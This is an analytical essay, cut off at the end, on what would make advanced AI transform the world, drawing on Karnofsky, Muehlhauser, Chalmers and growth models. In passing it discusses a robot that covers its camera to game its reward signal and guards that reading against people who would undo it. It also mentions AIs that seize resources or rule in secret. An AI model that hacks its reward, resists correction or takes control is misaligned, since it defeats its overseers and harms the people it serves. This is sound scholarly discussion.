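# When advanced AI would transform the world beyond recognition, and when it would change little

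## The difference between what an AI can do and what it changes

Transformative artificial intelligence (transformative AI) is AI that causes a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term refers to AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities. Writers on the subject often describe this change as following from the creation of a system far more able than any person. Whether a very capable AI must alter the world beyond recognition is a separate question. Such a change would be so broad, deep and lasting that the institutions and statistics of the earlier world no longer described the new one.

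Predictions of how much advanced AI would change the world differ widely. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI and factory farming, describes only two futures as plausible. Either AI progress slows down, because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop, or superintelligent AI makes the future "radically weird", with digital minds and Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star and catch its energy). A speaker in Epoch AI's recorded conversation *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is much more cautious. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. The speaker imagines a system that is as good as humans at everything and cheap to run, and is still unsure whether the economy would then grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The two views differ partly because the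 post is about superhuman AI, while the speaker is imagining a system that only equals humans. The rest of the disagreement is about what a capable machine would do, and what the world around it would let it do.

### Capability, effect and value

A system's capability is what it can do. Its effect is the difference it makes to the world, and the value of that effect is how good or bad the difference is. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam result is evidence of capability, but learning about the effect requires looking at law firms and courts. Large effects do not require much intelligence either, since cars rearranged cities without having any.

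Equally large changes can also be good or bad for people. In *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), the theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak sketched five futures. In AI-Fizzle, progress in the technology stalls. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia, AI brings change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which reduces poverty in Futurama but extends surveillance and enriches a tiny elite in AI-Dystopia. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, machines improve themselves without human help and are almost a new species. They look after people in Singularia, while in Paperclipalypse people die out. Aaronson and Barak add that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

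How good a world transformed by AI would be depends partly on one's standpoint, as the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity*. One can ask how good the world will be for oneself and the people one cares about, or how good it is, from a neutral standpoint, that such a world exists. If nonhuman systems replaced humanity altogether, that would plausibly be bad for us. Chalmers nevertheless sees a case for calling it good from the neutral standpoint, at least for someone who thinks the value of lives depends on their intelligence and complexity.

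None of the five worlds has an enormously capable AI that leaves human life roughly as it was. Little changes in AI-Fizzle, but that is because AI falls short of expectations, costs too much or perhaps, like nuclear power, meets political obstacles.

### Goals, utility functions and reward signals

Whether such a machine is possible depends a good deal on its goals, the states of affairs it acts to bring about. A utility function makes goals exact by giving every possible outcome a score. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Chalmers observes that an AI that follows decision theory needs a utility function, and that whoever writes the function in effect controls the AI's values.

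Designers have looser control over a machine that learns. After each attempt, they give it a number, called the reward signal, and a training procedure adjusts the machine so that behaviour that earned high numbers becomes more frequent.

Suppose a cleaning robot is scored using its own camera. A program counts the specks of dirt in the camera's picture and subtracts the count from 100, so with 40 specks on the floor, the robot starts at 60. It can reach 100 by sweeping the whole floor, or by dropping a cloth over the lens and leaving all 40 specks where they are. While the robot can only sweep, it has to clean the floor to get a high score. Once it is able to reach the lens, a high score no longer shows that the floor is clean.

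Whether a cleaning robot has reason to cover its camera with a cloth instead of sweeping depends on its goal. If its utility function depends on how clean the floor is, it has an outward goal, meaning one about the state of the world, and covering the camera gains it nothing. But if its utility function depends on the camera reading, the cloth gains it as much as an hour of sweeping, for less effort. Raising one's reward signal directly, without doing the job, is called wireheading. Training on the reward signal does not by itself determine which of these goals the robot ends up with.

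Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Chalmers calls it AI++ and suggests that such a system is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This defines only ability. A superintelligent robot with the camera goal would be superb at controlling its camera reading, but the definition doesn't imply that it would care about the floor, the house or the economy. It might still attend to them to protect the reading, if someone were likely to come and remove the cloth. All this assumes that future machines have something like goals, which Chalmers admits may be "a sort of anthropomorphism" but keeps as a working assumption.

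### What can come between ability and effect

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known case that superhuman ability must end the familiar world. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended" (Vinge 1993, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

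Vinge's argument is about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the animals, and they would also make yet more intelligent machines. Vinge called this the Singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word for a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the Singularity, and wrote that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

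Vinge's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the greater intelligence "drives progress". An intelligence that applied itself to something else might not drive any progress, however superhuman it was. His comparison with the rise of humankind does not support the assumption, because humans spread over the Earth with drives to survive and reproduce that natural selection had given them, and a machine that people design need not have the same drives.

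Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level, and then to superintelligence, unless a "defeater" intervenes. He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be motivational ("an absence of motivation or a contrary motivation") or situational ("other unfavorable circumstances", such as a global war or a shortage of energy). Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, though he also thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

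Chalmers drew this distinction for the creation of ever more capable systems. He is categorical about their effects: "If there is AI++, it will have an enormous impact on the world." But the distinction applies to effects too. A superintelligence with the power to remake the world could have no aim that calls for doing so, or it could have the aim but run into laws, scarce materials and slow customers. Chalmers counts human efforts to block AI, by legal, financial or military means, as motivational. When discussing the effects of an AI that already exists, it is clearer to keep "motivational" for the AI's own aims and to count human resistance as part of its circumstances.

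Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on circumstances of this kind. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and an effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, and many of the limits on its power lie outside it, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay causes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens objects that they move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", since the effects may be gradual only at first.

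Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In November 2025, they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agree that "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they expect such systems to need long periods of feedback from the real world. Their case for slow change therefore depends largely on the capability arriving slowly, and it gives little reason to expect slow change once strong AGI is in use.

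Another weakness of motivational defeaters is that they have to hold for every system. Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI that greatly valued creating more capable successors would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. He grants that this may be right if such an AI comes first, but if it comes later, other advanced systems may keep it in check. The same reasoning applies to AI's effects on the world. One superintelligence with no interest in the world might leave it alone, but its makers would probably consider it a failed product and build another.

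### The range of outcomes

George Dvorsky, who writes about the future of technology, lists some of the stranger possibilities in Gizmodo's *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity*. An AI might devote itself to its own pleasure. It might launch itself into space and vanish, or retreat into a minute region of space and ignore people. It might rule in secret, and the world could then look familiar long after the AI had taken control. In the remaining entries, humanity defeats the machines, aliens make contact, or the owners of a simulation we live in switch it off. Dvorsky gives no probabilities and calls some of these outcomes speculative. The list shows how many different things a superhuman machine might do, but it is poor evidence that a machine would do any of them.

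*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, is a more systematic catalogue. It sorts several dozen scenarios by the power of the AI and by whose action causes the harm: a programmer's mistake, a terrorist's plan, the AI's own aims, or a conflict between several AIs. It covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation, so it leaves out futures that people would welcome. Its scenarios include AIs that take the Earth's material, an AI that ignores humanity and moves its activities into space, and AIs that stop working.

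Between them these sources yield five broad outcomes:

- AI spreads slowly into ordinary life, at the pace at which firms, courts and hospitals change their habits.
- An AI takes over the world's resources for a goal of its own. It need not be hostile. Chalmers's example is a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence; he would not expect humans to survive it in the long run.
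- An AI turns inward, to its own reward signal or its own states.
- An AI leaves Earth, and what happens to the people who remain depends on what it does on the way out and whether it lets them build another.
- AI transforms the world in a way that people want, as in Singularia.

An AI takeover and a welcome transformation would both make the world unrecognisable, and they may require equally capable AI. They differ in what the AI aims at. An AI whose aims don't involve the outside world may be no less capable, but the world might change little as a result.

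### AIs that halt

Turchin and Denkenberger use "halting" to cover much more than a crash. An AI may halt because of a bug, perhaps one that it wrote into its own code while improving itself. It may enter an endless loop, which looks like a halt from outside, or it may finish its task. It may also hack its reward function and give up all outside activity, though they think it might instead keep building more memory to hold an ever larger number, which could be dangerous for everyone else. Finally, it may encounter what they call "philosophical landmines", ideas that stop a mind that takes them seriously. For instance, an AI might notice that no observation of the world proves that any goal is the right one, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop acting.

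They infer from Alan Turing's halting problem that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, but Turing's result only rules out a general method that works for every program. For many particular programs, one can prove that they stop or that they never do. The lack of a general method also doesn't make a halt likely.

The landmines are doubtful too. An ideal agent does not derive its utility function from evidence, so it has no reason to stop when it discovers that evidence cannot support that function. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think this kind of halt is most likely in designs that can modify their own goals. In *A Map*, his earlier draft of the scheme from 2015, Turchin explains that an AI with access to the code of its objectives could simplify them to zero. He also argues that a machine that keeps getting better at solving problems will complete any task in a finite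 time and then have nothing left to do. Many goals, such as keeping people alive, have no end point, but Turchin suggests that the machine could arrange for these to continue without it. He also finds the idea in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where AIs cease all visible activity about ten years after they begin.

Turchin and Denkenberger consider late-stage halting unlikely, but they still list it among the catastrophes. An AI that halts in the laboratory leaves the world as it was, whereas a mature AI may already be running infrastructure, people's brain implants and the defences against other AIs, all of which would stop with it. Robots might keep operating, and Turchin and Denkenberger warn that military drones could start wars of their own without central supervision.

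## The Industrial Revolution as the yardstick

Whether an AI's effect on the world counts as large depends on what it is compared with. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) chose as his yardstick the two largest changes he could think of in human history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had helped found, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. In his short definition, AI is transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution. He believes both permanently changed the nature of civilisation. Because two such changes have happened within about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

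Karnofsky admits that the short definition leaves a lot to judgement, so he adds a detailed one. An AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, without their help, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
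- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

He thinks anything that fits the detailed definition would quite likely fit the short one, though neither strictly implies the other.

Neither definition requires consciousness, emotions or a general likeness to the human mind. Karnofsky reasons that a grantmaker wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and debates about a machine's inner life don't answer that question. A machine could also have an enormous effect while lacking most human abilities. Karnofsky imagines a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system would be transformative even if it could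 do little else and therefore didn't count as AGI.

The description about jobs, however, concerns only what an AI could do. Karnofsky expects a system able to do most of the world's work to bring about a major economic transformation, which is reasonable if people put it to work. But a superintelligence that cared only about its own camera reading could have all the necessary abilities and do no work for anyone, so it would meet the detailed definition without meeting the short one.

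### Six measures over three thousand years

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures of human well-being with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE and settled on six: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses in food, fuel and raw materials, war-making capacity, and the share of people who live in a democracy. He uses war-making capacity as a stand-in for technological power in general, since a society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also fly people and goods there.

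All six measures change sharply soon after 1800. Before then, global life expectancy probably varied between 25 and 30 years, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Less than 1 per cent of people lived in a democracy in 1800.

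The worst catastrophes in recorded history hardly show up by comparison. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's population, and that the First World War and the 1918 flu pandemic together killed about 4.1 per cent. By his estimates, the Second World War killed more people than any other event, but it is only a small kink on the chart of world population, after which the earlier trend continues. He therefore has no precedent for a catastrophe that would throw well-being back to its pre-industrial level. He guesses that one should start to worry seriously when an event kills 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.1 billion people when he was writing. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and adds that global authoritarian rule could bend the curves downwards without killing nearly so many.

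Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from how Muehlhauser drew the charts. He had no year-by-year data on life expectancy or poverty for most of the period, so he drew slowly rising lines that could not show the Black Death. He accepts that true data would show downward spikes, but thinks life expectancy recovered quickly each time. The estimates for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no long-run data on happiness or people's relationships, which may have changed much less than the things he charted. The GDP estimates are better evidence of flatness, because they rise and fall before 1800 and those movements are still tiny compared with what followed. He also assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the bend in the charts, an assumption he considers "quite plausibly wrong".

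Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, agrees with Muehlhauser about how much living conditions improved, but how sharp the turn was is a separate question. Anything that grows by a constant percentage looks flat and then suddenly steep on an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, constant percentage growth is a straight line, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

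The bend in GDP passes this check. In the nearly three thousand years before 1800, the highest GDP per person was little more than twice the lowest. In the following century, GDP per person more than tripled.

People living through the Industrial Revolution would not have seen a sharp turn. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, a history essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the gradualists have won the argument among economic historians. They hold that the revolution was real but slow, and that the famous inventions came gradually in a few small sectors. The turn after 1800 looks sharp only on a chart that covers thousands of years.

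### Three tests and three levels

Karnofsky's definition has a single threshold, but many technologies below it have had large effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) therefore proposes three tests.

A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They consider this essential to transformative change at every level, but it's a weak test on its own. One of their examples of an irreversible change is the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878, which is now very unlikely to be replaced by a better layout.

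A change is broad if it affects many aspects of life, and extreme if it is large for its time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, citing Muehlhauser's work, look for extreme change in measures of human progress and well-being. They admit that breadth and extremity may not always go together, but focus on cases where they do.

From the tests they build three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education.
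- Transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society. One sign would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.
- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also radically change the measures of human progress, or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible.

They use "transformative" more broadly than Karnofsky does. A technology can reach their middle level with much less effect than the Industrial Revolution had, and only their top level matches his definition. It is simplest to keep "transformative AI" for Karnofsky's meaning and to describe their middle level as change on the scale of electricity, their own example.

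### Nuclear weapons, electricity, industry and surveillance

Nuclear weapons count as irreversible, because people cannot forget how to make them and every great power has to take them into account. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider their effects narrow because they fall mainly on warfare and international relations, which fairly describes what has happened since 1945. But the levels are defined by what a technology could do, and a large nuclear war could affect every aspect of life and reverse two centuries of progress. Taken literally, the definition of the top level fits nuclear weapons at least as well as the definition of the bottom level does.

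Electricity is irreversible too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think trying to eliminate it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, including by disrupting health care and trade. It is also broad. Economists class it as a general-purpose technology, one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many applications and many effects on other technologies. It is harder to judge whether it is extreme. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say electricity alone did not change the measures of well-being as the Industrial Revolution did. But most of the rise in those measures came after electricity had begun to spread. GDP per person grew nearly tenfold in the twentieth century, compared with a little over threefold in the nineteenth.

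Part of the answer is the paper's definition of the Industrial Revolution, which includes the long period of growth that followed the introduction of steam and coal. Electricity is therefore one of the things that made the revolution so large. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted in the paper, describes the revolution as a phase transition after which "the old parameters no longer hold". Understood this way, it passes all three tests, though its irreversibility has a limit. Nobody could deliberately take the world back to 1750 in an orderly way, but a catastrophe might undo much of the progress since then.

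Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give AI-driven mass surveillance as an example of a present technology that might reach the lowest level without further technical advances. They think it could irreversibly change state powers, policing and privacy, but that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. A government can switch cameras off, but the change becomes hard to reverse if the government uses them to suppress everyone who would want them off.

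Surveillance could also have much broader effects if it made authoritarian rule robust, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge. The effects could even be extreme if authoritarian rule spread worldwide and reversed the growth of democracy, one of Muehlhauser's six measures. Karnofsky likewise says a leap in surveillance might or might not be transformative, depending on how it played out. So the same cameras and software could fall at any of the three levels, depending on who used them and whether anyone could stop those users.

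### Humans as the main force in events

Karnofsky described a larger change in a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. After it, "humans as we know them" would no longer be the main force in world events. Civilisation might end, or it might change so much that people like us no longer existed or made up only a very small part of the population.

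One possible route is through what Karnofsky calls digital people, who are fully conscious but made of software. They could copy themselves and work far faster than ordinary humans could follow. Another is AI that expands across the galaxy for its own objectives, making humans fairly irrelevant. He also considers the even larger possibility that whatever becomes the main force locks in its values and fills the galaxy with stable civilisations for billions of years. In his summary of the argument, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he says the result could be a radical utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.

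Karnofsky presents this as a higher bar, but it also shifts the question from how much the world changes, as in the 2016 definition, to who or what directs events. In one outcome Dvorsky listed, an AI rules in secret. Humans would no longer be the main force, but their lives might continue much as before. Conversely, people who kept full control of their machines could use them to cause a change far larger than the Industrial Revolution.

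The popular Technological Richter Scale combines the two ideas. Nate Silver, a writer known for his election forecasts, proposed it in his book *On the Edge*, and *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes his description at length. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase, and inventions become rarer as the numbers rise. A half-formed thought in the shower scores 1. Post-it notes score 6, and credit cards score in the low 7s. Cars, electricity and the internet score 8, while fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press score 9. A technology scores 10 if it defines a new epoch and changes the fate of the planet, as AI would if it replaced humanity as the dominant power on Earth.

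Silver places nuclear weapons at 9, above electricity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place them a level below electricity. He concedes that nuclear weapons may have no obvious effect on daily life in a country they protect, but he ranks them by expected value, and they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. The rankings differ because Silver gives weight to a possible nuclear war, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mainly count changes that have already happened.

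The scale also has no unit. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. Zvi thinks it belongs in the low 6s at best, and polled his readers to check. Judgments like these can rank inventions roughly, but no measurement supports the claim that each step is ten times the one below.

Newman, who works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, applied the scale to AI in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*. His "Richter 10.0 AI" consists of AI that can do nearly everything people can do, robots nearly as good at physical tasks, and advances in materials and manufacturing. He thinks it could be as important as the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, the only earlier event he rates a 10. He also thinks it could lead to what he calls the Unrecognizable Age.

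He accepts that regulation, worries about jobs and other bottlenecks will slow things down, but only "for a while". To show how machines might get round these obstacles, he imagines a company or nation landing ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they would need no permits and displace no human workers. If their number doubles every year for ten years and then every six months, there are about ten trillion of them by 2075.

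The arithmetic is right, but the robots go to Ceres because someone spends a trillion dollars to send them, and they keep multiplying because that is their task. Newman's list, like Karnofsky's description about jobs, describes abilities. It becomes a prediction only if we also assume that some person or machine will use those abilities for a project on this scale.

### Objections to the criteria

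Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by an AI's "potential" for change, because nobody can know in advance what a given system will lead to. That makes sense for a government deciding what to prepare for, but it allows a system to qualify as radically transformative even if it changes nothing. A promising technology can have little effect for a very long time. Muehlhauser mentions that Heron invented a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing.

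Zvi's scoring of AI is an unusually clear example of the gap between potential and effect. When the best available models were at the level of GPT-4, he considered a score of 8 already certain, but conceded that AI's impact so far had not reached a 7. We can meet this objection by considering potential only in forecasts and judging an outcome only by what happens in it.

Hindsight is a harder problem. An article from the think tank AIER reports that living standards stagnated, and even fell somewhat, in the second half of the eighteenth century, then rose markedly between 1800 and 1850. An observer in 1790 who looked at living standards would have had little reason to think a great transformation was under way. Open Philanthropy tries to address this in a footnote to a later note on its definition, suggesting that developments up to 1810 may have essentially guaranteed the revolution's eventual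 impact, even though most of that impact came later. On this view, AI could likewise make a transformation unavoidable before anyone feels it.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't help an observer recognise that moment, because a transition that is bound to happen and one that will stall can look the same at the start. This matters less for an imagined AI, since one can imagine the full course of events and then ask how the world has changed. Any judgement about the AI in use today has to be provisional.

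Another objection is that no single technology made the Industrial Revolution, so it may be unfair to ask whether AI could match it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think steam power drove the change at first, but they find no clear evidence that any one technology has ever caused radical change by itself. They reply that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that produces many, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. And Karnofsky requires only that AI be the most significant driver of a transition, not its sole cause. These replies are enough to keep the comparison.

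The word "comparable" causes more confusion. Open Philanthropy found that most people unfamiliar with its work misunderstood its definition. It suspects this is partly because people talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller.

Scholars don't agree on how many industrial revolutions there have been either. *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* proposes five requirements: revolutionary new technology, a different way of working, a basic shift in workplace relations, new kinds of community, and worldwide social and economic change. By that standard there have been only three industrial revolutions. Only one stands out on Muehlhauser's charts. Someone who expects AI to match the third, brought by computers, is predicting far less than Karnofsky had in mind.

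Muehlhauser's figures can rule some things out. A universal cure for cancer would be a wonderful achievement, but it would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere, which is under a tenth of the gain since the Industrial Revolution and so not comparable. However, neither he nor Karnofsky says whether half the gain would be enough, or what to conclude if only some measures changed. A threshold for economic growth, such as 30 per cent a year, is more exact but covers only output. Some vagueness therefore remains, and it matters most for outcomes near the border.

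### The criteria that remain

An outcome counts as comparable to the Industrial Revolution if it meets all of these conditions:

- The change actually happens. What the AI could have done does not count.
- It is practically irreversible, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense.
- It is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life on Earth.
- It is extreme. It moves long-run measures such as health, wealth, energy use and political freedom by amounts similar to the shift after 1800, in either direction.

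An AI that brings about such an outcome is transformative. The last condition doesn't specify whether the change is for better or worse, because a transformation need not improve anyone's life. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture, as more people came to live under intense hierarchy and even in slavery.

For the world to become unrecognisable, the earlier measures and institutions must also no longer fit it. The Industrial Revolution meets this condition only in part. It changed how people worked and governed themselves, but Muehlhauser could still use the same six measures for 1000 BCE and 2000 CE. A world of digital people would be harder to describe with those measures. Life expectancy at birth, for instance, has no clear meaning for a person who can be copied, paused or reset. Human extinction would also meet the condition,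 since no human lives would be left to measure.

Whether humans remain the main force in events is best treated as a separate question, because an AI that filled distant galaxies might make humanity insignificant on a cosmic scale without changing life on Earth.

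## An economy growing by 30 per cent a year

Economic output is the easiest part of an unrecognisable world to measure. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The present rate is about 3 per cent. For growth to count as explosive, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires output to be 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster.

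An economy growing by 30 per cent a year doubles its output in 2.6 years and increases it almost fourteenfold in ten. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years and the same fourteenfold increase about 89. The nearest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year while catching up with richer countries and reached about 15 per cent at its fastest.

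### Why growth used to speed up

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gives strong reasons to dismiss transformative AI this century. He found that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Over a much longer period, though, the growth of world output has accelerated. It first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400, and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

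David Roodman fitted a model to the long-run record of economic growth, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. A simple curve through the same data reaches infinity by 2047, so the economy must depart from that trend at some point.

Davidson thinks the feedback loop that once accelerated economic growth has already stopped. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in developed countries had fewer children as they became richer. If AI could replace people in production and research, higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could accelerate again.

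The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but limited. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. The regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth acceleration, and the ancient figures are too uncertain to show which description is right.

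### When machines can do all the work

The case for explosive growth doesn't depend on ancient history, because it also follows from the models economists use for modern economies. A common one is:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L labour. The exponent a, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.3, measures how strongly output responds to capital. Doubling capital while keeping the same workers multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of only 23 per cent, because the workers are already busy with the machines they have.

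Each year, capital grows by the amount people invest, minus the amount that wears out. Suppose people invest 30 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out, and each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output. Investment then equals 10 per cent of the capital stock, so capital grows by 5 per cent. But because labour is fixed, output grows more slowly than capital, so each unit of capital yields less and less. When the yield has fallen to a sixth of a unit, all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital. Output is then only about 35 per cent higher than at the start, and it stops growing unless the population grows or technology improves.

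Now suppose machines can do all the labour, and people always build the same mix of machine workers and other capital. L then rises in step with K, so doubling the capital doubles both, and output doubles too. The formula becomes Y = B·K, where B is output per unit of capital and no longer falls. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate d, the growth rate is:

g = s·B − d

With full automation, growth no longer fades, but its rate depends on B, how much the machines produce relative to what they cost. If B is still a third, growth is 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year. If B is 1, growth is 25 per cent, and reaching 30 per cent takes a B of about 1.17.

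Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, with a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth would exceed 30 per cent a year if a machine that does one person's work cost less than about $15,000. At 2023 hardware prices, that is almost exactly the cost of matching one estimate of the human brain's computing power. An estimate ten times higher would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices, although hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. By the first brain estimate, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, so explosive growth would first require building enormous numbers of machines.

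Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research on this scenario and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

### When machines also do the research

With Y = B·K, growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if technology improves as well, because a design, unlike a machine, can be used in every factory at once. Doubling the factories and their workers doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it.

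But ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent, an exponent of 0.32. Growth accelerates if this exponent and the exponent on capital sum to more than 1. With full automation, the exponent on capital could be as high as 1. Even if scarce land or energy reduced it to 0.7, the sum would still exceed 1. In such models output reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could do that, so the models are at best a guide to a period of acceleration before some other limit stops it.

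More recent models show how the loops combine. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include one loop in which progress in one field of research helps others, and another in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data allows firms to automate more tasks, and investment in capital and the growth of data reinforce each other. Together they can produce explosive growth, though either alone produces only finite growth.

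All these results depend on how strong the loops are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated how strong the loop is in AI research. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. They avoid the term because people define it so differently, and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed.

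They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. They estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient, and they assume that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 6.5-point gain also multiplies research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15 per cent for each point.

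The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true gain per point is probably lower still.

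This doesn't rule out an acceleration later. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain, because they assume that research effort has been tripling each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing much faster than efficiency, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is above 15 per cent. Two contributors to the paper at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, call the estimate "very loose" in a note on the paper and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

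There are several ways for the loop to fade even after it has started:

- Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or of data.
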